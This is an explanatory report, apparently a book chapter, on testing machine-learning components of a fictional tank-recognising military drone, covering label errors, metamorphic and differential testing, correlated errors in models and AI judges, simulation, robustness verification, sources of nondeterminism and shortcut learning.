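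An annotator can label the same image differently at different times. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator whose labels served as the reference relabelled 232 frames after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. Of the 161 frames that received a visibility grade both times, 94% moved by no more than one grade, and 89% stayed in the same category when the grades were split into good and poor. An army should therefore expect more consistent labels for "tank or truck" than for the exact model of tank.

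The cause of a disagreement between labellers also matters, because it affects how to resolve it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a form of measurement and separates differences of interpretation from other kinds of variation. A third opinion or a sharper image could help two analysts who disagree about a blurred shape, but if they disagree about whether a burnt-out hull still counts as a tank, somebody has to write a rule. None of the reported percentages come from labellers working on infrared images of military vehicles, so they are only a rough guide to what an army would find.

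### Errors in standard test sets

Researchers long treated the labels in public test sets as correct. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues checked ten widely used sets of images, text and audio. A program compared each label with a model's predictions and flagged the most likely errors. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was reviewed. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. About half of the flagged items were mislabeled.

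The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, nearly 6%. Experts then examined a sample of images that the program had not flagged and rejected 16% of their labels, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. This higher estimate is open to question because more than half of the unflagged errors were images that showed two of the listed objects but had a label for only one, and the experts at first agreed on only 77% of the images.

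For a drone, missing labels may be a bigger problem than wrong ones. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four standard datasets, with at least 11 people per object. Between 1% and 4% of the original labels named the wrong class. The original labellers missed 11% of visible objects in the best dataset and 41.5% in KITTI, though the KITTI figure includes areas that its makers deliberately left unlabelled.

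### What random label errors do to a score

Suppose a test has two classes, "tank" and "not a tank", and 4% of its labels are wrong at random. A model scores a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong:

score = (accuracy × 0.96) + (error rate × 0.04)

A model that is right 99% of the time scores 0.9504 + 0.0004, or about 95.1%. One that is right 97% of the time scores about 93.2%, and a perfect model scores 96%. The 99% model still scores higher than the 97% model, although the gap is slightly smaller. A team that knows the label error rate can calculate the true accuracy from the measured score.

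Label errors affect pass-or-fail results more than rankings. Suppose the fictional drone recognised 92% of 200 tanks and misidentified 0.7% of 1,000 civilian vehicles as tanks, but 4% of the labels in each group were swapped. The group labelled "tank" would then hold 192 tanks and 40 civilian vehicles, and the drone would report about 177 of these 232 as tanks, or 76%. The group labelled "civilian" would hold 960 civilian vehicles and 8 tanks, and the drone would report about 14 of these 968 as tanks, or 1.4%. The drone met both requirements with the correct labels, but the wrong labels would make it fail both. This would be unfair to the contractor, but it wouldn't put a bad drone into service.

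### Errors that labellers and model share

Label errors are often systematic, and a model can learn a systematic error. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the errors they found were mainly of this kind. Suppose the same people labelled the training images and 1,000 test images, and mistook distant bulldozers for tanks in 40 of the test images. Two models are each right on 99% of the other 960 images, but only one has learned the labellers' mistake. Scored against the labels, that model gets about 99% and the other about 95%, even though the other identifies more of the objects correctly.

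| Model | Right about the 40 bulldozers | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the mistake | 0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Did not learn it | 99% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

The worse model scores almost four points higher, even though it would attack bulldozers, because it makes the same errors as the test labels. Random errors in the labels lower a good model's score.

Some evidence of this comes from real test sets. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the ImageNet images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet fell from first on the wrong labels to 29th on the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Rankings on the whole test set hardly changed. The researchers couldn't say exactly why the large models did so badly on the corrected labels. Part of the reversal may come from how the images were selected, since a model closely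 related to ResNet-18 had helped to pick them out.

Penquitt and colleagues found another reversal in KITTI when they scored detectors against the fuller labels. YOLOv8-L, which was trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7, while Grounding DINO, a more general detector without that training, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. YOLOv8-L had apparently learned to ignore objects that KITTI's labellers left out, partly because of the deliberately unlabelled areas. The rankings in the other three datasets were mostly stable.

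Slides from the Department of Defense's AI office, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), suggest using a model's test results to find possible label errors. This is an easy way to find labels that differ from the model's output, but it would miss all 40 bulldozers, because the model's output matches their labels. Automatic checks also miss other kinds of label error. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Klees, Cakaj and colleagues, 2025) tested such checks on KITTI's pedestrian labels, and the best methods still missed up to 66% of the errors. The drone's test team could park a bulldozer on the range and fly past it a few dozen times, knowing what the vehicle was without relying on the labellers.

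## Ways to test without knowing the right answer

An army with a million unlabelled drone images can't afford to label them all, and some of the labels it pays for will be wrong. Testers can still learn something from the unlabelled images. They can alter an image and check that the model's answer stays the same, or run several models on it and look for disagreements. They can also simulate scenes whose contents they already know, or prove mathematically that no small change to an image alters the answer. All of these methods except simulation can miss a mistake that models make consistently.

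### Metamorphic testing

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when a tester changes the input in a known way. For the drone, one such rule is that light haze must not change the class of a vehicle. The test team would apply it in three steps:

1. Run the model on an unlabelled image and record its answer, say "tank".
2. Add light haze to the image and run the model on the hazy copy.
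3. Compare the two answers, and report a violation if they differ.

*Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) points out that testers can detect a violation without knowing the right output for either input. If the model answers "tank" and then "truck", at least one answer is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Testers can also work out a minimum error rate. If the model changes its answer on 30 of 200 pairs, it has made at least 30 mistakes in 400 answers, or 7.5%.

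Other relations require the output to change in a predictable way. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of flipping an image, which keeps the label but moves the box around the object. If a tank's box is 200 pixels wide and starts 100 pixels from the left of a 1,000-pixel-wide image, it should start 700 pixels from the left in the mirror image.

These tests find many errors. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) describes a tool that pastes an extra object into a real photograph and checks whether the detector's results stay consistent. From 292,206 images, the tool found 38,345 erroneous results in eight commercial detectors, or about 13%. Those detectors are old, but researchers still use the method on newer models. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) applies six relations, including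 rotation, scaling and shear, to a model that lists and counts the animals, plants and rubbish in underwater images.

The hard part is choosing relations that are true. Thick haze can hide a tank completely, and then the model should change its answer. The team could set the limit by measuring how much haze people can tolerate and still recognise the tank, as Hu and colleagues did for frost. Rotating a picture taken from straight above is harmless, but rotating one taken from low down turns the horizon on its side, a view the drone may never encounter. If the team pastes a tank into a picture of a museum forecourt, the right class is still "tank" but probably not "enemy tank".

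*A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) separates relations that a classifier must satisfy from those its users only expect. Breaking a necessary relation indicates a fault, while breaking an expected one shows only that the classifier does not behave as users want.

A program can also satisfy a true relation and still be wrong. Yu and Guo (2023), in *Retromorphic Testing*, give an example from ordinary software. They put a wrong coefficient into a program for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. For the signal 1, 0, 1, 0, the faulty program returned 2, 1, 0, 0 instead of 2, 0, 2, 0. In a correct program, adding 1 to the first number of the signal adds 1 to every number of the output. The faulty program's output also rose by 1 throughout, to 3, 2, 1, 1, so it passed a test of this relation.

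Similarly, a recogniser that calls 200 combine harvesters tanks in clear weather, and again in haze, gives 400 wrong answers without a single violation. More varied relations might expose these errors, but testers need a way to choose them. Testers of ordinary software often try to run as much of the code as possible, but Srinivasan and Kanewala (2022), in *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization*, note that a single input can run all the code of a machine learning program, because the program's behaviour depends on its training data. They instead prioritised the relations that changed the data most, which improved fault detection by up to 40% over ordering them by code coverage.

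### Differential testing

In differential testing, the team runs several recognition models on the same unlabelled images and examines the disagreements. Suppose the drone's model and a second model disagree on 600 of 10,000 images. Experts who take 67 seconds per image, as they did in Northcutt's study, could check those 600 in about 11 hours, while checking all 10,000 would take about 186 hours.

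*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes several successes in finding faults by comparing the outputs of different versions of a system. One research group compared models that steer self-driving cars and treated an image as a likely failure when one model's output differed from the rest. Another compared three software libraries for running neural networks, using 30 models and 11 datasets, and found several bugs and more than 100 inconsistencies. But this method detects a fault only if at least one version gives a different output.

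The value of agreement therefore depends on how often models make the same mistake. Suppose two recognisers each name 5% of civilian vehicles as tanks. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the vehicles. In the 1980s, some engineers made this argument for hand-written software. They proposed writing a critical program twice, running both versions on many inputs, and assuming the output was right whenever the versions agreed.

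In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other, and each program passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted 28th program.

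Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight failed at once on two of those inputs.

The faults came from ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. About half the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities often failed together.

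Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalise too far from one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They did not conclude that multiple versions were useless. Supporters of the technique still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### Shared errors in learned models

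Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how much shared mistakes matter. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

For the drone, the false claim is that a civilian vehicle is a tank. The table applies the formula to two recognisers that each mistake 500 of 10,000 civilian vehicles for tanks.

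| Correlation of errors | Vehicles both call tanks | Share of each model's mistakes that comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 144 | 29% |
| 1 | 500 | 100% |

The middle row is realistic for language models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 of them judge claims in five datasets, and the correlation for their written answers was 0.25. For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false.

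Buying the second model from another developer may not help much. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method of reading the internal activity, it was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%).

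*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models, when two got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

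Voting doesn't remove shared errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

All these results come from language models, so the figures may not carry over to models that recognise tanks, though the cause probably does. If two contractors train on images from the same labellers, who mistook distant bulldozers for tanks, both models can learn the mistake and agree on the wrong answer. Contractors are especially likely to share images of rare enemy vehicles, because few such images exist.

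### AI models as judges

A test team could also use a large vision-language model to label the drone's images and then score the recogniser against those labels. This is differential testing that treats one model as the oracle, and errors that both models make distort the scores. In the invented example below, the vision-language model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the only possible labels are "tank" and "not a tank".

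| Recogniser | Right answers | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Right answers the judge rejects | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 800 | 80 | 20 | 86% |
| Stronger | 980 | 15 | 85 | 91% |

The judge gives the weaker recogniser 6 points too many and the stronger one 7 too few, so a gap of 18 points shrinks to 5. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used real models as judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. This is a problem for an army that wants to test a recogniser better than any existing model, because the judge would probably underrate it.

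A panel of model judges provides less information than the same number of independent judges would. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Testers can also partly check judges without labels by presenting a claim and its opposite separately, such as "this vehicle has tracks" and "this vehicle has no tracks". If two judges accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The check misses a judge that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, since those answers are consistent.

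The researchers also trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one about 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but 64% to 66% of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors on labelled examples for each model it scores, so the team would still need some labels, though fewer.

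### Simulation

In a simulation, the testers know the right answer because they made the scene. The drone's team would build a three-dimensional landscape, place tanks and trucks in it, and have a program calculate what the camera would record. The program can label every vehicle exactly, including how much of it is behind a hedge. The team would then run the recogniser on these images and compare its answers with the labels. With enough computing time, it could cover all 115,200 combinations of distance, weather and other conditions, which were too many to test on the range.

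Running a large number of tests can reveal rare faults. In Knight and Leveson's million tests on simulated radar data, one fault made a program fail 607 times. A fault that rare has almost a 90% chance of causing no failures in 200 tests. The researchers estimated that a million tests represented about twenty years of operation.

Their test inputs were easy to simulate because the programs needed only a list of points on a plane and some settings. A drone's camera records lens blur, sensor noise, mud, dust and heat shimmer, but a rendered image includes only the effects that programmers thought to add. Missing effects can bias a test in either direction. The recogniser may miss rendered tanks because their surfaces look unnatural, or find them too easily because they all have clean outlines. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that learned models may be sensitive to features people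 consider irrelevant, so an image that looks convincing to an engineer may still be a poor test.

Testers therefore have to validate the simulation. The drone's team could recreate each of its 200 real passes over tanks, with the same height, angle and light, and run the same model on both versions. They would need to compare the results pass by pass, because the totals can match even when the misses differ. Suppose the drone recognises 184 tanks on the range and 184 in the simulation, but only one of the 16 misses is the same in both, which is about the overlap expected by chance. The simulation has then correctly predicted the average for those conditions, but not which tanks the drone will miss.

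The guidebook suggests combining live tests with a series of simulations, in which detailed, expensive ones are used to check the simplifications in cheaper ones. The most realistic simulations run the weapon's actual software in real time, so the government has to buy the rights to use it. Even then, validation methods can't show that a simulation is accurate in conditions with no live data if the system's behaviour may change abruptly there. For example, an army could render an enemy tank that it has never photographed, but it would have no real images to compare with the result.

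A simulator also can't always supply the right action. Its data include the tanks' locations, but there may be many acceptable routes for finding them. In that case, testers can combine simulation with metamorphic relations. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes earlier projects that varied the geometry or surroundings of simulated drone flights and checked whether the drones still behaved consistently.

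### Proofs of local robustness

Metamorphic testing covers only the altered images that the team makes. Formal verification can cover every possible image within a stated range. The usual property is local robustness, meaning that no small change to one particular image alters its class. If x₀ is the original image, f(x) is the class that the model gives image x, and ε is the largest allowed change to a pixel value, the property is:

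for every image x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f(x) = f(x₀)

With ε = 2/255, each pixel value may rise or fall by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even a tiny image has far too many such variants to test one by one.

A verification program instead calculates limits on the model's scores. It starts with the allowed range of each pixel value and works out, layer by layer, how high or low each later number could go. Suppose the score for "tank" can't fall below 0.61 and the score for "truck" can't rise above 0.44. Then no allowed change can make the model classify this tank as a truck. The program repeats the comparison for every other class. If the ranges overlap, it splits the problem into smaller cases with tighter limits. It either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an altered image that the model classifies differently), or runs out of time without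 an answer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of these programs combined calculated limits with case-splitting, as they had in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The table gives the results of the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, on some of the image problems.

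| Problem | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector, 52 × 52 pixel images | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor objects, tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These rates can't be compared directly, because the size of the allowed changes varied and the set of small photographs left out easy cases. Still, programs can now prove robustness properties of networks as large as some practical recognisers. The object detector's task is closest to the drone's, but a high-definition video frame has more than 700 times as many pixels as one of the detector's images. No program proved any robustness property for the three traffic sign networks, although two of them were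 right on more than 95% of normal German test images. High accuracy on ordinary images therefore doesn't guarantee that a program can prove a network robust.

Verification programs can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one incorrect result or failed to support a counterexample they reported. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, had no such errors.

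The allowed changes are also much smaller than those a drone would meet. In the indoor problem, a typical camera movement was a hundredth of a millimetre, while a drone can easily arrive half a metre lower than planned. Researchers are trying to cover larger, more realistic changes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends proofs to changes of camera viewpoint and tries them on a model that classifies runways.

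Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this may make it less accurate. In one example from Ladner and colleagues, a network for small photographs was right on 83.5% of test images, and both right and provably robust to changes of 2/255 on 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, was right on 57.2% and both right and provably robust on 35.5%.

Those percentages required labels because the formula doesn't include the right answer. It compares f(x) with f(x₀), the model's output for the original image. A model that classifies every image as a tank satisfies the formula for every image and any ε. If the drone's model mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, a proof of robustness shows only that small changes to the image won't correct the mistake.

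Requiring robustness at a large ε can force a model to misclassify an image. Suppose a distant tank and a distant truck produce images that differ by no more than five brightness steps at any pixel. If the model is robust around the tank's image at ε = 5/255, it must give both images the same class, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

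## What nondeterminism means and which kinds matter in tests

The robustness formula treats the drone's model as a function f that gives exactly one output for each input. A frozen neural network fits this description because it combines fixed weights with the pixel values, and the same numbers give the same result. Many texts on testing AI, including the one by Marijan and Gotlieb, call learned components nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs, but this is mathematically wrong for a frozen network. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) reran four image classifiers and a text classifier on a real computer with the same inputs, and every output score matched to the last bit.

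Marijan and Gotlieb also apply the word "nondeterminism" to systems that keep learning and to behaviour that is merely unpredictable. A model that always calls one image a tank and a nearly identical image a truck is hard to predict, but it isn't nondeterministic. Testers need to separate six sources of variation because each requires a different remedy.

| Source of variation | Did older weapons software have it? | What testers can do |
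|---|---|---|
| Deliberate random choices | Yes, in some planning and search programs | Record the random seed, and test many seeds |
| Arithmetic that varies with the chip or workload | Yes, but it rarely changed a decision | Test on the chip that the weapon carries |
| Timing between processes | Yes | Log the timing, and repeat tests on real hardware |
| Randomness in training | No | Test each trained model as a separate product |
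| Extreme sensitivity to the input | Partly, close to thresholds in the code | Save the exact sensor data and replay it |
| Learning during use | Rarely, and within limits that programmers set | Freeze the weights, or save and retest each version |

Only random choices, varying arithmetic and timing can make the same system give different outputs for the same input. In the other three cases, either the model or the input has changed.

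### Random choices and timing

Some programs make random choices on purpose. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) gives the example of randomised path planning and distinguishes it from algorithms that are merely brittle. A computer usually generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. A team that records the seed can replay the program's choices, but a test with one seed shows only one of the program's possible behaviours.

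*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) examines three systems that gave different results when a test was repeated. An industrial lift controller varied because it assigned lifts to passengers by randomised search. A robot arm varied because its learned model turned random noise into movements. A small rover steered by a neural network varied mainly because of its simulator and the software that passed messages between its programs. If a camera image reaches the rover's network a few milliseconds late, the network responds to a slightly different position.

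Timing faults are common in hand-written software too. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a fault in a small drone system that appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. The developers took several months to eliminate it.

Such faults are hard to diagnose, because an engineer who removes part of a test and sees the failure disappear can't tell whether that part mattered. Valle and colleagues therefore ran the shortened tests several times and compared the failures statistically. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out events that added irrelevant variation.

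### Rounding in language models

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of chip and on the batch size (the number of requests a server processes together).

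In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured nondeterminism in a language model with 235 billion parameters. The researchers set the model's "temperature" to 0, which turns off random sampling, so that it always chose the highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word). They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City".

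The researchers traced the variation to batch size, which depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Many engineers had blamed processor cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the researchers made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. Without it, an analyst who asks a language model to rank command posts could get a different ranking when the server is busy, even with the same data and prompt.

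Different chips cause more variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on four sets of problems, using three types of GPU without random sampling. Depending on the model and the problem set, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different texts on at least two of the GPUs. A token changes only when rounding shifts the scores by more than the gap between the top two candidates. In about 1% of choices, the top candidate was at most 11% more likely than the runner-up. A long answer contains thousands of choices, so it probably includes some that rounding can change. Fixing the order of additions in most of the model removed the differences in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, and left one problem with differing texts in the twelfth.

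A setting labelled "deterministic" may not produce identical scores. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs with two models. For one of the models, all four configurations still gave mismatched scores when they varied the batch, split up the prompt or reused stored results. Their own program gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons, and they supported it with computer-checked proofs.

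Speed is the main obstacle to wider use. *LLM-42* (2026) found that, with the earlier method, a single request that needed determinism could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) uses a method with less overhead that keeps the fast arithmetic and pads each batch to a fixed shape.

### Rounding on the drone's own chip

A drone doesn't share its processor with other users, so batch size is less of a concern. A bigger risk is that the team tests the model on a workstation but the drone runs a compressed version. Engineers often round a model's numbers to 8-bit integers to fit it on a small chip.

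*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) compared one image classifier on several processors, including chips for vehicles and small devices. At full precision, every pair compared agreed on all 1,000 images. With the same 8-bit model, two processors agreed on all 1,000 only if they used the same routines for integer arithmetic. Otherwise they agreed on 958 to 965, although accuracy stayed about the same.

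Accuracy can hide these changes because they partly cancel out. In one of Rane's 8-bit conversions, 4.07% of the answers changed. The conversion corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. In a typical case from another conversion, the original model gave "golden retriever" a probability of 14% and "cocker spaniel" 12%, and the converted model reversed their order.

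Each converted model can still give the same answer every time, so repeated runs on one chip wouldn't reveal the problem. The team has to compare the workstation's answers with the drone's, image by image. Rane found that an efficient way to do this is to use the 200 training images on which the original model came closest to a tie. These images exposed all 40 converted image classifiers that had changed at least 0.5% of their answers, and they raised no false alarms about the exact conversions.

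The team should also check that both machines received the same input. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), five phones ran the same classifier on the same photographs, and two gave different answers from the other three. The researchers suspected the phones' software for opening JPEG files and found that those two phones had loaded different pixel values.

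### Training, sensitivity and learning in use

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. Fixing both doesn't make the result repeatable on every computer. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers repeatedly and found a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.027 with different random seeds and 0.02 with fixed seeds. Most of the variation therefore came from the GPUs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy but very different individual predictions. If a model is frozen, this randomness ends before testing starts, but a retrained version is a new function and needs its own tests.

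Sensitivity is the most important source of variation on a test range, where no team can recreate an image exactly. The Department of Defense guidebook calls the result "practical irreproducibility". If the drone flies past the same tank twice, the model may answer "tank" once and "truck" once without being nondeterministic. A team that saved the raw images can replay them on the same chip, get the same two answers, and study the failure. A team that saved only the drone's reports can't tell sensitivity from a timing fault.

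Hand-written software can also change its output abruptly, as the arming rule does at 300 metres, but an engineer can find that threshold in the code.

If a system learns during use, it may give a different answer for the same saved image a month later. According to a paper published by IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, such systems have no stable end state to test, so a conventional test provides only a snapshot. A team can save the weights before each mission and repeat its tests on them, but the tested version may then change during the mission.

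### How small differences grow in flight

A route planner works in a closed loop, in which each output changes the next input, whereas the recogniser's output doesn't alter the image it was given. Suppose the drone's planner learned by reinforcement to choose a heading from the camera image. The heading determines where the drone goes, and therefore the next image and the next heading. If two flights start a millimetre apart, the planner may correct the difference or increase it.

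While the difference is small, this formula describes its average growth:

difference after t steps ≈ initial difference × e^(λt)

The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.18 per step, a one-millimetre difference grows to about 8 metres after 50 steps, which could put a hedge between the drone and a tank. If λ is −0.18, the difference shrinks to almost nothing over the same 50 steps.

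Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured λ for learned controllers in simulations without randomness. In one example, they changed the starting angle of a walking figure's torso by 0.0005 degrees. After 50 steps the walks had clearly separated, and the total scores varied widely. All three training methods gave a positive λ on the complex tasks (standing, walking and running). On simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, two of the methods gave a negative λ, so small differences died out.

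None of these tasks involved flight, so the figures don't transfer to a drone. But they show that a controller can score well on average and still be unpredictable from one run to the next. Penalising the effect during training reduced it. Hand-written autopilots also work in closed loops, but engineers can often choose equations under which small errors provably shrink.

Language models have a similar loop, since each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. One early choice between "Queens" and "New York City", and other close choices after it, could therefore lead to 80 different texts.

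Nondeterminism can change a test's verdict. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) reports that a drone in repeated simulations of the same obstacle course sometimes took different paths, and that some tests passed in some runs and failed in others. This was most common in corner cases, where testers most want a clear verdict.

### What 20 passes in 20 runs support

When results vary between runs, one pass shows only that the drone can succeed. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a language model commanded simulated drones. Of 17 trials that had passed, only 14 passed again when repeated, though the researchers had also updated some of the software in between.

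Suppose the drone's planner completes its route in 20 runs out of 20. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is p²⁰. The team can find the lowest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence by setting that chance to 5%:

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

Twenty straight passes therefore support only the claim that the success rate is above about 86%. A drone that fails one flight in ten has a 12% chance of passing all 20. The take-off fault in *HIFuzz*, at one failure in seven, would have about a 5% chance of going undetected. Demonstrating a much higher success rate takes many more runs.

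The calculation also assumes that each run is a fresh sample of the conditions that matter. If the team shows a frozen recogniser the same stored image 20 times, or runs a fully deterministic simulation 20 times from the same state, the 20 runs count as only one test. Twenty flights on one calm afternoon are better, but they support the 86% figure only for calm afternoons.

Retests can distort the result further. Suppose a drone succeeds in 80% of flights, and the team repeats only the failures and counts a successful second attempt as a pass. The apparent success rate is then 80% plus 80% of the remaining 20%, or 96%. To avoid this, the team has to set the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

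### Whether forcing determinism helps

Engineers can make much of a weapon's software deterministic by fixing its random seeds, order of arithmetic and process timing. This makes faults repeatable but not rarer. In an invented example, a team compares two planners that each fail in 5% of runs by flying both through 100 simulated scenarios, 20 times each.

| | Random planner | Deterministic planner |
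|---|---|---|
| Failures in 2,000 runs | About 100 | 100 |
| Scenarios with at least one failure | About 64 | 5 |
| Chance that a failure recurs on the next run | 5% | 100% |

The deterministic planner is much easier to fix, because engineers can replay each failure until they find the cause. If the random planner fails a scenario, it will probably pass when the team reruns it, so the team may be tempted to dismiss the failure as a glitch. Determinism also saves testing time, because one run per scenario is enough and the team can use the other 1,900 runs for new scenarios.

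Repeatability can also help an enemy. If the planner always fails at a certain arrangement of roads and smoke, an enemy who discovers this can try to recreate the arrangement. Some random variation in routes also makes a drone harder to ambush, so a buyer might reasonably want the planner to record its seeds in the field rather than fix them. If the team fixes a seed only for the tests, the verdict covers just one of the many behaviours the drone will have in use.

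Determinism is also a property of one implementation. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deals with two implementations that are each deterministic but produce different outputs, so a buyer who changes the drone's chip can't assume that the old results still apply. Deterministic outputs can still be wrong, and Qin and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require correct ones.

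## How training data and retraining change what a test result shows

The fictional drone's arming rule began as a written requirement, "300 metres", which a programmer turned into a line of code. An engineer can read both. The tank recogniser was built from a collection of labelled images, which served as the requirement because nothing else stated what counts as a tank. The collection also replaced most of the code, because the training program derived the weights from it. An unbalanced collection can therefore put a fault in the weapon even if nobody writes a faulty line of code.

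An engineer can't find that fault by reading the weights, because weights generally have no straightforward meaning, as the Department of Defense guidebook notes. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) add in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that many of the developers' decisions are hard to work out from the finished system. They want assessors to inspect the training data, compare it with data from where the system is used, review the source code and, where possible, retrain the model themselves. A buyer who receives only the weights has to infer from the model's behavior what it learned.

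### Shortcut learning

Suppose the drone's developers collect 1,000 images of tanks, 950 of them on sand, and 1,000 images of civilian vehicles, 50 of them on sand. The rule "sand means tank" correctly classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 images, or 95%. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the images for testing, the rule will score about 95% on those too, because they have about the same mix of vehicles and backgrounds. The table shows what happens to a model that has learned only this rule.

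| Test images | Tanks recognised | Civilian vehicles named as tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the collection | 95% | 5% |
| Every vehicle on sand | 100% | 100% |
| Every vehicle on grass | 0% | 0% |
| Half of each kind on sand | 50% | 50% |

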